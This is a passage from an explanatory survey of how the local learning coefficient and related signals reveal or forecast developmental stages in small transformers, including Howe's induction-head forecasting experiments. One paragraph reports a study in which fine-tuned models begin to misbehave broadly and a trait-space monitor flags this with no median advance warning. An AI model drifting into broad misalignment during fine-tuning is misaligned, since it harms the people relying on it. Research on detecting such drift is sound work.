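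| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

Zero is the best guess for a network that ignores the examples, since the hidden weights are as likely to be negative as positive. LR1 therefore resembles the bigram stage of the language model, because in both the network first learned the best prediction that doesn't use earlier context. LR2 accounts for over four fifths of the total fall in loss. During this stage, when the network started to learn from the earliest examples in a sequence, it temporarily became worse at predicting the later answers. At around step 23,000 it stopped getting better at refining its estimate with the later examples, but its use of the early ones kept improving for the rest of training. None of these changes produced a plateau in the LLC, so they all fall within a single stage.

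LR3 and LR4 are the most interesting stages for using the LLC as a detector. Together they lasted 280,000 steps, more than half the run, but the loss fell by only 0.12, about 4% of its total decrease. Meanwhile, the LLC fell by 56.4, a third of what it had gained in LR1 and LR2. If each unconstrained parameter lowers the LLC by 0.5, this drop is equivalent to about 113 parameters becoming unconstrained.

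The network's behaviour also changed during these stages. Hoogland and colleagues tested it on inputs drawn from a wider distribution than the one it trained on. When the variance of the inputs was more than about three times the training value, its in-context learning got worse, mostly between steps 75,000 and 130,000. Its predictions continued to improve on typical inputs and on problems whose hidden weights were unusually large.

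The network's final normalisation step may be part of the cause. At each position, the network holds 64 numbers, and this step multiplies each one by a learned weight before they reach the output layer. During LR3 and LR4, many of these weights shrank to nearly zero, and the network's predictions came to depend on a handful of the 64 numbers. If a normalisation weight is exactly zero, the output weight that would have multiplied that number can take almost any value without affecting the result, which is the kind of freedom that lowers the LLC. In LR4 the shrinkage spread to earlier normalisation steps. The researchers had included no weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values) or other explicit pressure towards simplicity, so the shrinkage came from ordinary training.

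Hoogland and colleagues call this explanation a conjecture. The argument holds strictly only when weights are exactly zero, and theirs were small but nonzero. They also don't know whether it accounts for the whole fall in the LLC. Under the theory, an ideal Bayesian learner should favour the more degenerate of two solutions with the same loss from the start, so it is puzzling that a network would settle on the other first and then move.

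LR3 and LR4 are the strongest evidence from these two networks that the LLC could be useful as a warning. A developer watching the average loss would have seen a slow, slight improvement and no sign that the network was becoming less robust. The loss curve clearly shows where LR3 begins, but only as the point where the large improvements end. The LLC turned from rising to falling there, so a developer could infer that something was being reorganised, but not what. To discover that the network now failed on large inputs, they would still have to think of testing it on them, and a developer who ran that test regularly would find the problem without the LLC. The change was also slow, so this case shows that the LLC can detect a hidden change but provides little evidence about abrupt ones.

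### A network whose stages can be calculated

The link between a particular change and a particular movement of the LLC is clearer in the 18-parameter network of polygons that Chen and colleagues studied. Its data are synthetic. In each example, only one of the six inputs is nonzero, and its value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

In the researchers' gradient descent runs, each on 1,000 examples, the network moved from one polygon to another. The longest sequence they report starts with a square, in which the network represents four inputs and handles the others badly or not at all. The network then moved to another kind of square, then to a pentagon, and then to a variant of the pentagon.

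That last step can be worked out by hand. In the plain pentagon, the network represents five inputs and always outputs zero for the sixth. In the variant, it always outputs the sixth input's average value, which is 1/12 because the input is active a sixth of the time and averages a half when it is. This reduces the expected squared error by (1/12)², or about 0.0069, which matches the difference between the two losses that Chen and colleagues give, 0.06874 and 0.06180.

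The LLC rises from 7 to 8.5, as it does between the pentagon and the hexagon, because the same three parameters can no longer vary freely. They are the two coordinates of the sixth input's direction and its bias (a constant added to the output). The output is exactly 1/12 only when the bias is 1/12 and both coordinates are zero.

In each stage, this network learns one piece of knowledge about the data, and the size of the jump in the LLC corresponds to the number of parameters needed to hold it. Nobody can count parameters this way for a language model, where LLC estimates are useful mainly for comparing checkpoints, so the rise of 8.62 during LM4 does not mean that induction heads took up about 17 parameters.

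### A general solution that appears and then fades

In LR3 and LR4 the regression transformer lost some of its ability to handle unusual cases. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) examined a more dramatic version of this loss, which Panwar and colleagues had observed in 2024. The experiments again used synthetic regression problems, now with eight hidden weights and sixteen examples, and a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. The important difference is that all but one of the networks saw problems from a fixed pool, which ranged from a single set of hidden weights to 32,768 sets. The remaining network got new weights every time.

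Two strategies work well on such data. One is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the examples with a mild pull towards zero. It works for any weights, including ones that were not in the pool. The other is to memorise the pool and compare each memorised set of weights with the examples. Suppose a network has memorised two sets, A and B, and the squared errors so far add up to 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. With the amount of noise in these data, the best memorising strategy averages the predictions of the two sets, counting A's about 55 times as heavily as B's. Memorising always gives the lower loss on the pool, but it fails on problems from outside the pool.

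Carroll and colleagues tested the networks on problems with new weights as they trained. What happened depended on the size of the pool:

| Sets of weights in the pool | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Goes straight to memorising |
| 6 to 8 | Partial move towards the general solution, then memorising |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches the general solution, then abandons it for memorising |
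| 182 to 256 | Approaches the general solution, then ends between the two |
| 362 or more | Reaches the general solution and stays |

In the middle of this range, the error on new problems falls and then rises again, even while the network's predictions on its training problems improve. The final network therefore generalises only if training stops near the low point.

The researchers could see the turn without specifying the two strategies in advance. They recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at every checkpoint, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the predictions varied most. The second direction lined up with the difference between memorising and the general solution. When they plotted each network's path through training, the paths for medium-sized pools bent towards the general solution before heading to the memorising one.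 The two directions in the plot together capture only 27.5% of the variation in the predictions.

They explain this by the trade-off between loss and LLC in Watanabe's free energy formula. The general solution has a somewhat higher loss, but for pools of moderate size it should also have a lower LLC, since the network does not need parameters to store the pool. Bayesian learning would then favour the general solution at first and the memorising solution later. With a very small pool there is little to memorise, so the memorising solution has both lower loss and lower LLC, and the general solution is never favoured. With a very large pool, the memorising solution's advantage in loss is so small that the switch would come extremely late.

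To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. As the pool grew, the LLC of the memorising networks rose, and it overtook that of the general solution at around the pool size where fading begins, as the explanation requires. Two other findings fit the explanation less well. The LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising once the pool exceeded 32, although the researchers had expected it to keep growing. They suspect that these networks only approximate the memorising strategy. The theory also implies that every network should eventually leave the general solution, but those with large pools never did. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including too little training and too few parameters.

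This test compares networks at the end of training. It supports an account of why the general solution fades, but it does not show that someone tracking the LLC during a run would have seen the fading begin. A developer also couldn't tell from the direction of the LLC's change alone whether a model had become more or less reliable on unfamiliar data. For the pools where fading occurs, the narrower solution has the higher LLC, so losing generality should raise the LLC. In LR3 and LR4, however, the network became worse at unusual inputs while its LLC fell.

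### Attention heads that divide the work

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) also reports a falling LLC, in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads trained on synthetic data to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The network reads the unsorted list and a separator, then produces the sorted list one number at a time. Earlier work by Callum McDougall had already shown that, at each position, the heads of such a network attend mainly to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copy it to the output.

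The baseline network passed through three stages. In the first hundred steps or so, it learned to sort, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. In the second stage, both curves flattened, and the ranges of numbers that the two heads could copy overlapped. In the third stage, each head came to handle its own ranges, and the LLC dropped moderately before levelling off. Urdshals and Urdshals call this division vocabulary-splitting. It appeared with and without weight decay, which again suggests that training can favour a simpler arrangement without any explicit penalty on complexity.

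As the heads divided up the numbers, the loss fell on lists like those in the training data but not on lists with more closely spaced numbers.

The LLC played a smaller part here than in the work of Hoogland and colleagues. The third stage begins when another measure, the circuit rank, starts to drop. The circuit rank is the sum of the ranks of the matrices that determine where each head attends and what it copies, and a matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it uses. Researchers can calculate the circuit rank exactly only for a network as simple as this one. The LLC is a useful check because it also shows that the new arrangement is simpler, but doesn't rely on the same knowledge of how the heads work.

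Urdshals and Urdshals also changed the training data and got a different sequence of stages. In lists of ten numbers drawn uniformly from the range, neighbours in the sorted list are on average about 4.7 apart. The researchers removed lists with wide gaps until the average fell to about 2.2. Networks trained on these lists went through similar early stages, but then the range of numbers that one of the heads copied gradually shrank, until the head began to suppress copying instead. Researchers had previously found copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Suppression made GPT-2 less confident in its predictions, but it made the sorting network more confident. The researchers suggest that in both cases it corrects how strongly the model copies, reducing copying in GPT-2, which often copies wrongly, and increasing it in the sorting network, which is nearly always right.

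They varied the length of the lists, the range of numbers and the gaps themselves, and concluded that the average gap and how much the gaps vary largely determine which kind of specialisation appears. Changing a statistic of the training data that few people would think to record was enough to change the final stage of a network with two heads, so stages found in small runs may not appear in a large one.

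### Measuring one attention head at a time

All of these studies estimate a single LLC for the whole network. If one part becomes more constrained while another becomes less so, the changes can cancel, and a change in a single head may be too small to notice. Hoogland and colleagues report that later work has estimated the LLC of individual sub-modules and on different kinds of data, to get a more detailed picture of development.

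*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues, first released in 2024) introduces a refined LLC that changes the sampling procedure in two ways. To measure one attention head, the sampler moves only that head's parameters and holds all others at their checkpoint values. To measure how the network handles one kind of text, such as computer code, it calculates the loss on that text alone. Wang and colleagues applied both changes to a two-layer, attention-only language model trained on human text. They tracked how the heads took on separate roles and could examine which kinds of text a head had specialised in.

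The refined LLCs of a network's parts don't have to add up to the LLC of the whole. In the two-weight network whose correct output is always zero, with loss w₁²w₂², the LLC is 1/2 at the point where both weights are zero. But if the sampler holds w₂ at zero and moves only w₁, the loss never changes, so the refined LLC of w₁ is 0. The same is true of w₂, even though the loss rises when both weights move away from zero. A low refined LLC for an attention head could therefore mean that the head does little, or that it does little as long as the rest of the network stays fixed.

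Head-by-head curves can help a researcher decide which heads to examine. The fall of 1.57 in LM3 doesn't show which of the model's sixteen heads was responsible, and Hoogland and colleagues identified the heads with scores designed for induction circuits. Refined estimates could point to a particular head before anyone knew what it did, but researchers have to run the sampler again for every head and every kind of text.

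Studies since the first version of Hoogland and colleagues' paper have mostly added variety, with regression networks that lose a general solution, heads that divide a task between them, and estimates for individual heads. Evidence from models trained on human text has grown more slowly. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of small attention-only model as Hoogland and colleagues. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* used a language model with 14 million parameters, about four times as many, and researchers have since looked for stages in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Hoogland and colleagues say that transformers with other architectures, data or training settings may not go through the same stages. Their five language-model stages recurred when they repeated the run from other random starting points, apart from differences late in training, but they kept the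 same architecture and text collection.

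## When the learning coefficient moves, has the network really changed?

Even an LLC curve with no estimation error can mislead, because the LLC can change while the network keeps computing exactly the same function, and it can stay constant while that function changes.

The LLC can change while the network's output stays the same. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁w₂² and the correct output is always zero. The loss is then proportional to w₁²w₂⁴, and the output is zero whenever w₁ is zero. If w₂ moves from 1 to 0 while w₁ stays at zero, the LLC falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

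Networks that behave differently can also have the same local learning coefficient (LLC). Chen and colleagues studied an 18-parameter network whose training data are symmetric across its six inputs. A pentagon solution that leaves out the first input therefore has the same loss and LLC as one that leaves out the sixth, although the two fail on different inputs.

These cases show only what is possible. How often either error happens in a trained transformer is an empirical question.

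### Matching stages to changes

Hoogland and colleagues could describe a change in the network for eight of the ten stages they found. The exceptions are LM5, which covers 33,000 of the language model's 50,000 training steps, and LR5, which covers 180,000 of the regression transformer's 500,000.

Eight out of ten probably overstates the method's success, because the researchers found the plateaus first and then searched each stage for something that had changed. A network that is still learning changes all the time, so a thorough search might find something in almost any stretch of training. A stricter test would divide the same runs at random points and check whether the changes fall closer to the LLC's boundaries than to the random ones. Some changes do fall close to the LLC's boundaries. The bigram score, for example, was best around the first one. The researchers claim only "suggestive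 evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked.

The LLC's rise of 3.56 in LR5 may not reflect a change in the network. When the researchers repeated the sampling on the regression transformer with different random noise, the estimates had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. Their main curve reuses the same noise at every checkpoint, which should cancel some of this scatter, but the rise is still too small to rely on.

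Some changes also began without a plateau. Late in LR2, the parameters that encode tokens and positions started to collapse into fewer directions, and several attention heads settled into fixed patterns regardless of the input. This looks like the start of the simplification later reflected in the falling LLC, but the LLC was still rising at the time.

There is better evidence that researchers can use the LLC to find structures they did not already know about. Wang and colleagues estimated it for individual attention heads and found a previously unidentified circuit for multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens. The LLC would be much less useful as a detector if it could only confirm known structures.

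Exact formulas for the LLC also offer some support. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. It derives LLC formulas for small networks with quadratic units and reports that the LLC tracks the emergence of generalisation during training. Researchers can check LLC estimates for these networks against the exact values.

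### What cheaper measurements show

Estimating the LLC takes a lot of computation. For the two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU hours to estimate it at every checkpoint. Measuring the loss takes almost no extra computation, so estimating the LLC is worthwhile only if it provides information that the loss does not.

In the regression transformer, the loss curve alone clearly shows two of the four stage boundaries, the starts of LR2 and LR3. The other two, at steps 126,000 and 320,000, came from the LLC. The first of these separates two stages in which the network was specialising in much the same way, and the second marks the start of LR5, where the researchers found no change. The LLC's long fall through LR3 and LR4, when the loss hardly moved, was more useful than these two boundaries. In the language model, the boundaries are harder to see in the loss.

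Hessian statistics revealed one of the four boundaries, and the loss curvature they measure sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the LLC. Both rose early in LR2, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell early in LR3, but from about step 120,000 the curvature rose again while the LLC kept falling.

The curvature's first turning point is close to step 23,000, when the network stopped getting better at using the later examples. No LLC plateau marks this change. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the Hessian reflected a real change that the LLC did not detect.

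Hoogland and colleagues also point out that the compute needed to estimate the LLC grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, while the size of the full Hessian grows with the square of that number. For 52,000 parameters, the full Hessian has about 2.7 billion entries. But programs can estimate its trace and largest eigenvalue without computing the whole matrix, so compute alone does not rule out the Hessian as a baseline.

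Other measures of complexity can also respond to a change. Hoogland and colleagues cite work by Angelica Chen and others on a language model whose attention began to follow the syntax of sentences. At that point, spikes appeared in the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to its parameters, and in the intrinsic dimension of the model's internal representations.

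### Do the same stages come back?

Hoogland and colleagues trained each of their two networks from five random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five language models, and LR1 to LR5 in all five regression transformers. The fall in LM3 is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise, although its cause is still unknown. The division into stages was least stable in LM5, the part of training the researchers couldn't explain, which split into two further stages in three of the five language models.

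Five matching runs can't rule out a sizeable minority of runs that develop differently. If one run in four did, all five would still match about 24% of the time.

An unreviewed experiment, described in a 2026 forum post, found much less regularity in a smaller network, a toy model of superposition like those Chen and colleagues studied. The experiment tracked a jump in the effective rank of the weights (roughly, how many independent directions they use) from about 1.81 to 2.00. Of 20 runs that differed only in their random seeds, only about a quarter showed the textbook plateau followed by a jump. About a fifth got stuck permanently in a worse solution.

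When the rank did jump cleanly, the LLC halfway through the jump was consistently higher than at random points in the same run. This partly supports the LLC as a sign of real change in the network. However, the network began to represent its inputs at around step 700, long before the jump in rank, and the measurable effect on the LLC came only with the jump.

The author's strongest criticism comes from varying the sparsity of the data, which is how often each input is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept exactly two inputs and never added more, so the jump did not happen. The LLC still drifted about three times as far as it did at 0.7, the experiment's standard setting. The author concluded that LLC drift is not a reliable signal that a circuit is forming.

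This comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. At a sparsity of 0.3 the network still has to learn its two inputs, and learning them should move the LLC. Changing the sparsity also changes the loss function, and the loss usually responds more strongly to the weights when inputs are active more often. The same sampler can then give larger estimates for reasons unrelated to circuits.

Proponents could also reply that Hoogland and colleagues place boundaries at plateaus, so an LLC that drifts steadily produces no boundary, however far it goes. This is a fair answer to the claim about drift, but it means that the size of a movement carries little information by itself, and even a fall as large as the 44.1 in LR4 needs other evidence. Plateaus can mislead too, since one marks the start of LR5. The direct test would be to run the plateau method on many networks that go through no transition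 and count the boundaries it reports.

The irregular runs may be a feature of very small networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports on much larger superposition models, including one with 10,000 inputs and 200 hidden units. In several settings repeated with ten seeds each, the final loss and the measure of how many inputs the network represents varied too little between seeds to see on the graphs. These results describe only the end of training, and the networks could have reached it by different routes.

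### Does free energy predict when a change comes?

If the theory described training well, it might also predict how long a network takes to move from one solution to another. Anish Lakkapragada tested this in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. He borrowed the form of the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its activation energy. He hypothesized that the logarithm of the transition time is linear in the difference in free energy between the solutions before and after the transition.

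He trained 500 small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 53, using 40% of the possible pairs to train each one. Only 168 grokked, and he estimated the LLC of each of those before and after. The points followed a downward line, which he counts as consistent with the hypothesis, but the line explained little of the variation between runs.

Lakkapragada then tried 60 toy models of superposition and defined a transition as a stretch in which the smoothed loss fell by at least a tenth of its total decrease. This time the line sloped upward, but it sloped downward when he used a simpler method of finding transitions that did not smooth the loss. He calls this experiment inconclusive.

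Even the first result is hard to interpret. Read literally, his formula gives an upward slope for any positive temperature, so it isn't clear that a downward one supports the hypothesis. The chemical analogy also points to a different quantity, the barrier between the two states. The speed of a reaction depends on that barrier, and a large difference in free energy between the states doesn't guarantee a fast change. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature, but the barrier is too high for it to turn into graphite on any human timescale. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work.

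### Testing the estimator where the answer is known

Some of these puzzles could come from the estimator instead of the network. The best check is to run the estimator on models for which mathematicians have worked out the true LLC.

In a 2023 hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated the local learning coefficient of modular addition networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons. The estimates differed from the theoretical value for an idealised network, but were within a factor of two of it. For networks that had learned to generalise, the estimates grew in proportion to the modulus, as the theory predicts.

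Lakkapragada found something similar in linear networks that pass 100 numbers through a narrower layer. The curve he fitted to the estimates had the predicted shape, but its coefficients were 13–14% too low.

Lakkapragada's test on polynomials had a more worrying result. A polynomial's true LLC should be half its number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow range. He suggests that different polynomials become the same function on a narrow range, which would lower the true LLC, but two different polynomials can't be equal at every point of an interval. A likelier explanation is that high powers of small numbers are almost zero. For inputs no larger than 0.5, the hundredth power is at most about 10⁻³⁰, so its coefficient has practically no effect on the loss and the sampler can vary it freely. His largest polynomials also had more coefficients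 than the 500 data points could determine.

The same thing could happen during training. If a network shrinks an internal signal without switching it off completely, the estimated LLC can fall while the true LLC stays the same. The fall would still reflect a real loss of sensitivity, but it could come from a change of scale in the network rather than a new way of computing.

The largest test of this kind is *From Global to Local*, by Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland. They built deep linear networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters, for which a published formula gives the LLC of the most degenerate solutions. The exact calculation for more typical solutions becomes infeasible as the network grows, so they tested those only up to about 10,000 parameters. The test at 100 million parameters therefore covers only one extreme type of solution. It still improves on the original check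 by Lau and colleagues, who compared their estimates with the lowest LLC that any solution of the network could have.

Every sampler tested got the average estimate about right at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD did so, many of its individual estimates failed altogether. A researcher studying a transformer has no true value to compare against, and so would have trouble choosing the right step size.

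The errors also depended on the type of solution. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions and too low at the most degenerate ones. The samplers that adapt their step size to each parameter gave estimates that were too high at typical solutions, but their estimates varied less. Both patterns tend to widen the estimated gap between a typical solution and a very degenerate one. If transformers behave the same way, a falling LLC curve would have the right direction but exaggerate the fall.

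Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on human text. The best adaptive sampler gave a consistent curve over training, but plain SGLD did not. When its step size was too large, the adaptive sampler failed obviously, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. The stages in the two-layer language model depend on LLC estimates from plain SGLD, so they could partly reflect sampling errors. Agreement between five seeds doesn't rule this out, because a biased sampler can make the same error in every run.

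### The same network, five different curves

All the deep linear networks in that benchmark were exactly at a solution. The usual estimate subtracts the checkpoint's own loss, which is a questionable reference point in the middle of training.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, starts from a method that estimates the LLC without a reference loss. Under the volume law, the sampled losses exceed the minimum by λ/(nβ) on average, and their variance is λ/(nβ)². Multiplying the variance by (nβ)² therefore gives the LLC, λ, whatever the minimum loss is.

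Researchers measure the loss on small batches of data, and random differences between batches add to the variance. In one of Cai's tests, nβ is 10,000 and each loss measurement has a typical error of 0.002. Averaging 64 measurements leaves a noise variance of 0.002²/64, and multiplying by 10,000² turns this into an error of 6.25, when the correct answer is about 0.55. Cai measures the loss repeatedly at each parameter setting, uses the scatter between the repeats to estimate the noise, and subtracts it. This correction lowered the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58.

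Cai then followed five small networks as they learned to classify handwritten digits over 100 epochs (passes over the training data), and calculated five versions of the curve.

| How the curve summarises the sampled losses | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, minus the checkpoint's loss (the usual method) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average, minus the lowest loss in the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
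| Average, minus the lowest loss found from the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for batch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, two of the curves rose and three fell. In all five networks, the corrected variance reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28–39%. The uncorrected variance fell over the same period because the batch noise, which made up 77.5% of the total at epoch 40, was shrinking.

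Cai's noise problem doesn't apply directly to the curves of Hoogland and colleagues, who use the average loss, where batch errors tend to cancel. The choice of reference loss and the slope of the loss at a checkpoint do affect those curves. The slope lowers the usual estimate and raises the variance by the same amount. When Cai removed the slope's contribution, the late rise in the corrected curve disappeared. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic at one chosen scale and does not call it an LLC. Cai studied only one type of small network and didn't test whether its computation changed at the low point.

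### What a curve can establish on its own

A change in the LLC curve is good evidence that the loss around the checkpoint has changed shape if it is larger than the scatter between repeated samplings and persists across different seeds, samplers and spring stiffnesses. Most of the stages in the two transformers persist across seeds, but the full curves come from one sampling method.

Even when a movement in the LLC passes every check, researchers can't tell from it which part of the network changed, or whether the network's behaviour changed at all. To find out, they need tests of behaviour, scores for particular attention heads, or experiments that remove part of the network. Showing that degeneracy drives a change would take a different kind of experiment, such as training a network under a pressure that keeps its LLC from falling and checking whether the change still occurs. A flat LLC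 curve is even less informative, since opposite changes can cancel and two different solutions can share an LLC.

The learning coefficient's curve is most useful in practice for showing researchers where to look for transitions. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have so far detected these transitions and matched them to known events mostly after training was over.

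## Can an abrupt change be forecast before it happens?

Researchers can forecast an abrupt change in at least one narrow case. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when individual small transformers would learn to copy repeated sequences, with about 15% of the time to the event remaining, and nearly all the predictions were correct. The forecasts relied on a known precursor and did not use the LLC. The published method for finding stages in the LLC curve can't make forecasts because it needs data from after the moment being assessed.

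### Why LLC stages come too late

Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve by fitting a Gaussian process to it, so each smoothed value depends on estimates from both earlier and later checkpoints. The smoothed value at step 8,500 of their language model, for example, depends partly on checkpoints saved after that step. The rule for placing boundaries also needs later checkpoints. A trough counts only if the curve turns up afterwards, and a pause in a rise counts only if the curve is flatter there than just before and just after.

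The language model's LLC fell by 1.57 in LM3, reached its minimum at step 8,500, and then rose as the induction heads formed. At step 8,500, a developer would have seen a small fall levelling off, which could have resumed, stopped or reversed. If the developer had waited until the LLC regained the 1.57 it had lost, and the rise in LM4 was even on a logarithmic scale of steps, the alert would have come at about step 9,600, some 1,100 steps into a stage that lasted 8,500. That is early enough to be useful, but the change would already have begun.

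An online version would have to smooth each point using only earlier checkpoints. Its designers would have to fix the sampler's settings and the size of movement that triggers an alarm before training, name the event the alarm is meant to precede, and test the alarm on runs in which that event never happens. Computing time is a smaller obstacle at this scale. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the language-model run with other seeds, they used fewer sampling chains, and estimating the LLC took about 2 hours per run on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning.

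The LLC might still give a forecast if it regularly rose or fell before a particular event. Its fall during LM3 is a candidate, since it came just before the induction heads formed and recurred in all five seeds, but Hoogland and colleagues did not evaluate it as a forecast. Lakkapragada's experiment in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* could not have produced a forecast even with cleaner results, because his formula needs the LLC of a solution the network has not yet reached.

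### Thirty networks that differ only in their seed

Howe criticizes earlier work for offering warning signs without scoring them as forecasts, which would require stating how uncertain they are and counting their false alarms.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed. The training data was a synthetic language in which each token makes certain next tokens more likely, and in which sequences recur later in the same passage. Howe varied the distance between repeats because networks in an earlier design could predict repeats from position alone, without induction heads. The event to be forecast occurred when a network's advantage in predicting repeated random strings reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. The alarm was triggered when the first layer's previous-token score reached 0.10. Previous-token heads supply the information that induction heads search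 for, so they should form first.

The event came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier (range 825 to 1,125). Networks whose alarm came early also learned to copy early. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 means that their orders match exactly.

A rule based on the training loss also reached a rank correlation of 0.977, using the loss threshold that Howe found worked best in hindsight. But the loss crossed that threshold a median of only 50 steps before the event, and in one run 25 steps after it, so the rule was detecting a change already in progress. Howe had originally planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone, and acknowledges that this was a mistake. A third signal, the slow early improvement in copying before the jump, gave no information about timing (a correlation of −0.03).

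*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) shows that a monitor can detect a change without giving advance warning of it. The paper studies models that begin to misbehave broadly during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. In the 24 runs where both the model and the monitor crossed the danger threshold, the alarm came before the model crossed it in 4, at the same step in 16 and after in 4, so the median lead was zero.

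Howe used 15 of the 30 seeds to estimate how much the delay between alarm and event tends to vary, and set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The event fell inside this interval in all 15 remaining runs. Looking inside the network narrowed the forecast to a 300-step window, whereas a developer who knew only the training settings would have had to allow for a range of 1,750 steps.

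To count false alarms, Howe set up 15 training runs in which induction could not develop. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so an induction head would have been no use, and five used single-layer networks, which can't form one. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. This was a surprise in the ten runs without repetition, because Howe had expected previous-token heads to form anyway, but their scores never rose above 0.061.

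### Blind tests and a trap

A rule tuned on one set of networks may fail on others, so Howe fixed every constant, recorded the rule in a public code repository and then trained new networks to test it.

| Blind test | What differed from the original runs | Forecast | Events inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wider network, less repetition in the data | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
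| Second | A different synthetic language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| Third | A learning rate not used before | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

The pass mark for the first test was 7 of 10. None of the blocked runs that accompanied the three tests set off the alarm.

Howe then tried to make the rule fail. In the original language, the current token alone is enough to predict the next one, so a previous-token head is of little use unless sequences repeat. Howe designed a "trap" language in which the token before the current one also affects the next, so previous-token heads help whether or not sequences repeat. In ten runs where induction was blocked, the heads still formed and the alarm went off every time, at steps between 650 and 4,400.

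The combined alarm fixed this by requiring both a high previous-token score and the first improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The copying sign was also unreliable by itself, going off too early in two of the ten normal runs. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of the trap language or the ten of the original one. In the ten trap-language networks that could learn induction, it put their event times in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had written the combined rule into the plan before running the experiment, so it was not fitted to these results.

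The trap matters more than the blind tests for anyone hoping to use such an alarm on a large model. A previous-token head is an ingredient of induction, but a network may also use it for other purposes, and there are many of these in human text. The ingredients of other capabilities probably have other uses too. Howe knew what the trap was and could design around it, and has not tested the combined alarm on other kinds of trap.

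### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The fixed delay of about 975 steps held in two blind tests but failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, or roughly 2,200 steps, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The 300-step interval would have missed these events by more than a thousand steps.

Across 80 runs in both languages, the alarm came at a nearly constant proportion of the time to the event, with a median of 84.3% and a range of 74% to 90%. The event therefore comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step, so an alarm at step 30,000 predicts the event at about step 35,700. The interval that Howe fixed before the third blind test runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, which here is from step 33,300 to step 40,800. That would give between 3,300 and 10,800 steps of warning.

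This more general rule is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, typical of the original 30 networks, it gives an interval of about 1,375 steps. The fixed rule gave 300, and the events in all 30 networks fell within a span of 1,750 steps. When the settings don't change, the proportional rule adds little to what a developer would learn from a few earlier runs, but it still works when the speed of training changes. In the third blind test, the events came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, near the middle of the interval. Five successes out of five is still a small sample. A rule that was right only 55% of the time would achieve that result about once in 20 attempts.

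Howe has no confirmed explanation for the 84% figure. The paper suggests that capabilities compete for the gradient, so other things the network could learn delay induction and lengthen the gap in proportion. The proportion might differ for another architecture or capability.

### How far the forecasts can be trusted

Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, counting the combined alarm where the simple one fails. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, since a rate that high would produce 33 clean runs in a row a little under 5% of the time. At a 9% rate, a developer watching for 50 capabilities that were not going to appear could get four or five false alarms per run. The estimate also assumes that future runs resemble these 33, some of which were easy cases, such as the networks with one layer.

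Howe, the sole author, trained small networks on a single consumer graphics card, and the work covers one capability. Howe published timestamped plans before generating the data but did not register them with an outside body. The paper's other results are more credible because it lists 11 failures, including the simple alarm in the trap language and the fixed delay.

The most serious limit is that the forecasts need an already identified precursor. Four years earlier, Olsson and colleagues had worked out how induction heads form. Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that a company training a frontier model has a single run and no blocked copies to calibrate against.

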